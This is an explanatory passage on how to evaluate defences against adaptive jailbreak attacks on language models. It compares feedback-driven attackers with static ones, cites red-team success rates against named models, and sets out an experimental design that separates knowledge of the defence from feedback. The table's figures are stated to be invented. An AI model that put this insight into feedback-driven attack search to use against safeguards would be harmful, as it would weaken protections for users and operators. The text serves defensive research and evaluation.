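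Feedback can help even if the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose someone has seven guesses to find a whole number from 1 to 100. Without feedback, seven different guesses succeed 7% of the time. If each wrong guess is answered with "higher" or "lower", seven guesses are always enough.

Wallace and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on language models. An attacking model made the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, where it could learn from earlier results. More queries helped in both cases, but the attacker did better with feedback, especially when it had many queries.

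Feedback may matter more against some models than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a search that builds on earlier replies succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 0.42% for single persuasive messages. Against its successor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 8.75% and 7.63%. The two methods differ in more than feedback, so these results are only weak evidence of its effect. In the same study, campaigns of 50,000 static attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Many attempts alone therefore did not produce a high success rate, though a rate of 0.2% would still mean 100 successes per campaign.

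A proper experiment would vary knowledge, feedback and computation separately. The numbers in this example are invented, and every attacker has 100 attempts:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker doesn't know the defence | 10% | 40% |
| Attacker knows the defence | 20% | 80% |

Knowing the defence adds 10 points without feedback and 40 with it. A study that compared only the weakest and strongest attackers would find a difference of 70 points and could not say how much came from either advantage. To build such a table for a real defence, researchers would need to:

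1. Use the same search method, starting attacks, victim model and definition of success throughout.
2. Give some attackers a description of the defence and others a description of a different defence, so that both have equally long instructions.
3. Let some attackers see the results of earlier attempts and hide these from the others.
4. Repeat the comparison with different numbers of attempts, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and limit the computation between attempts.
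5. Run every combination several times, with and without the defence, and test the final attacks in new runs.

Tests need to use several query budgets because attackers can learn about the defence from the replies they receive. An attacker that has seen a thousand replies may have already worked out the design, so telling it the design would add little.

If the defender also learns, researchers should stop its training and then train new attackers against it from several starting points. Plotting the attackers' success against the computation they used, as Tseng and colleagues did for Go, shows how much more computation an attack needs after a repair. These comparisons should hold the defender's false-alarm rate constant. Otherwise, a detector like the retrained WARD-2B could seem better at stopping attacks because it blocks most harmless pop-ups too.
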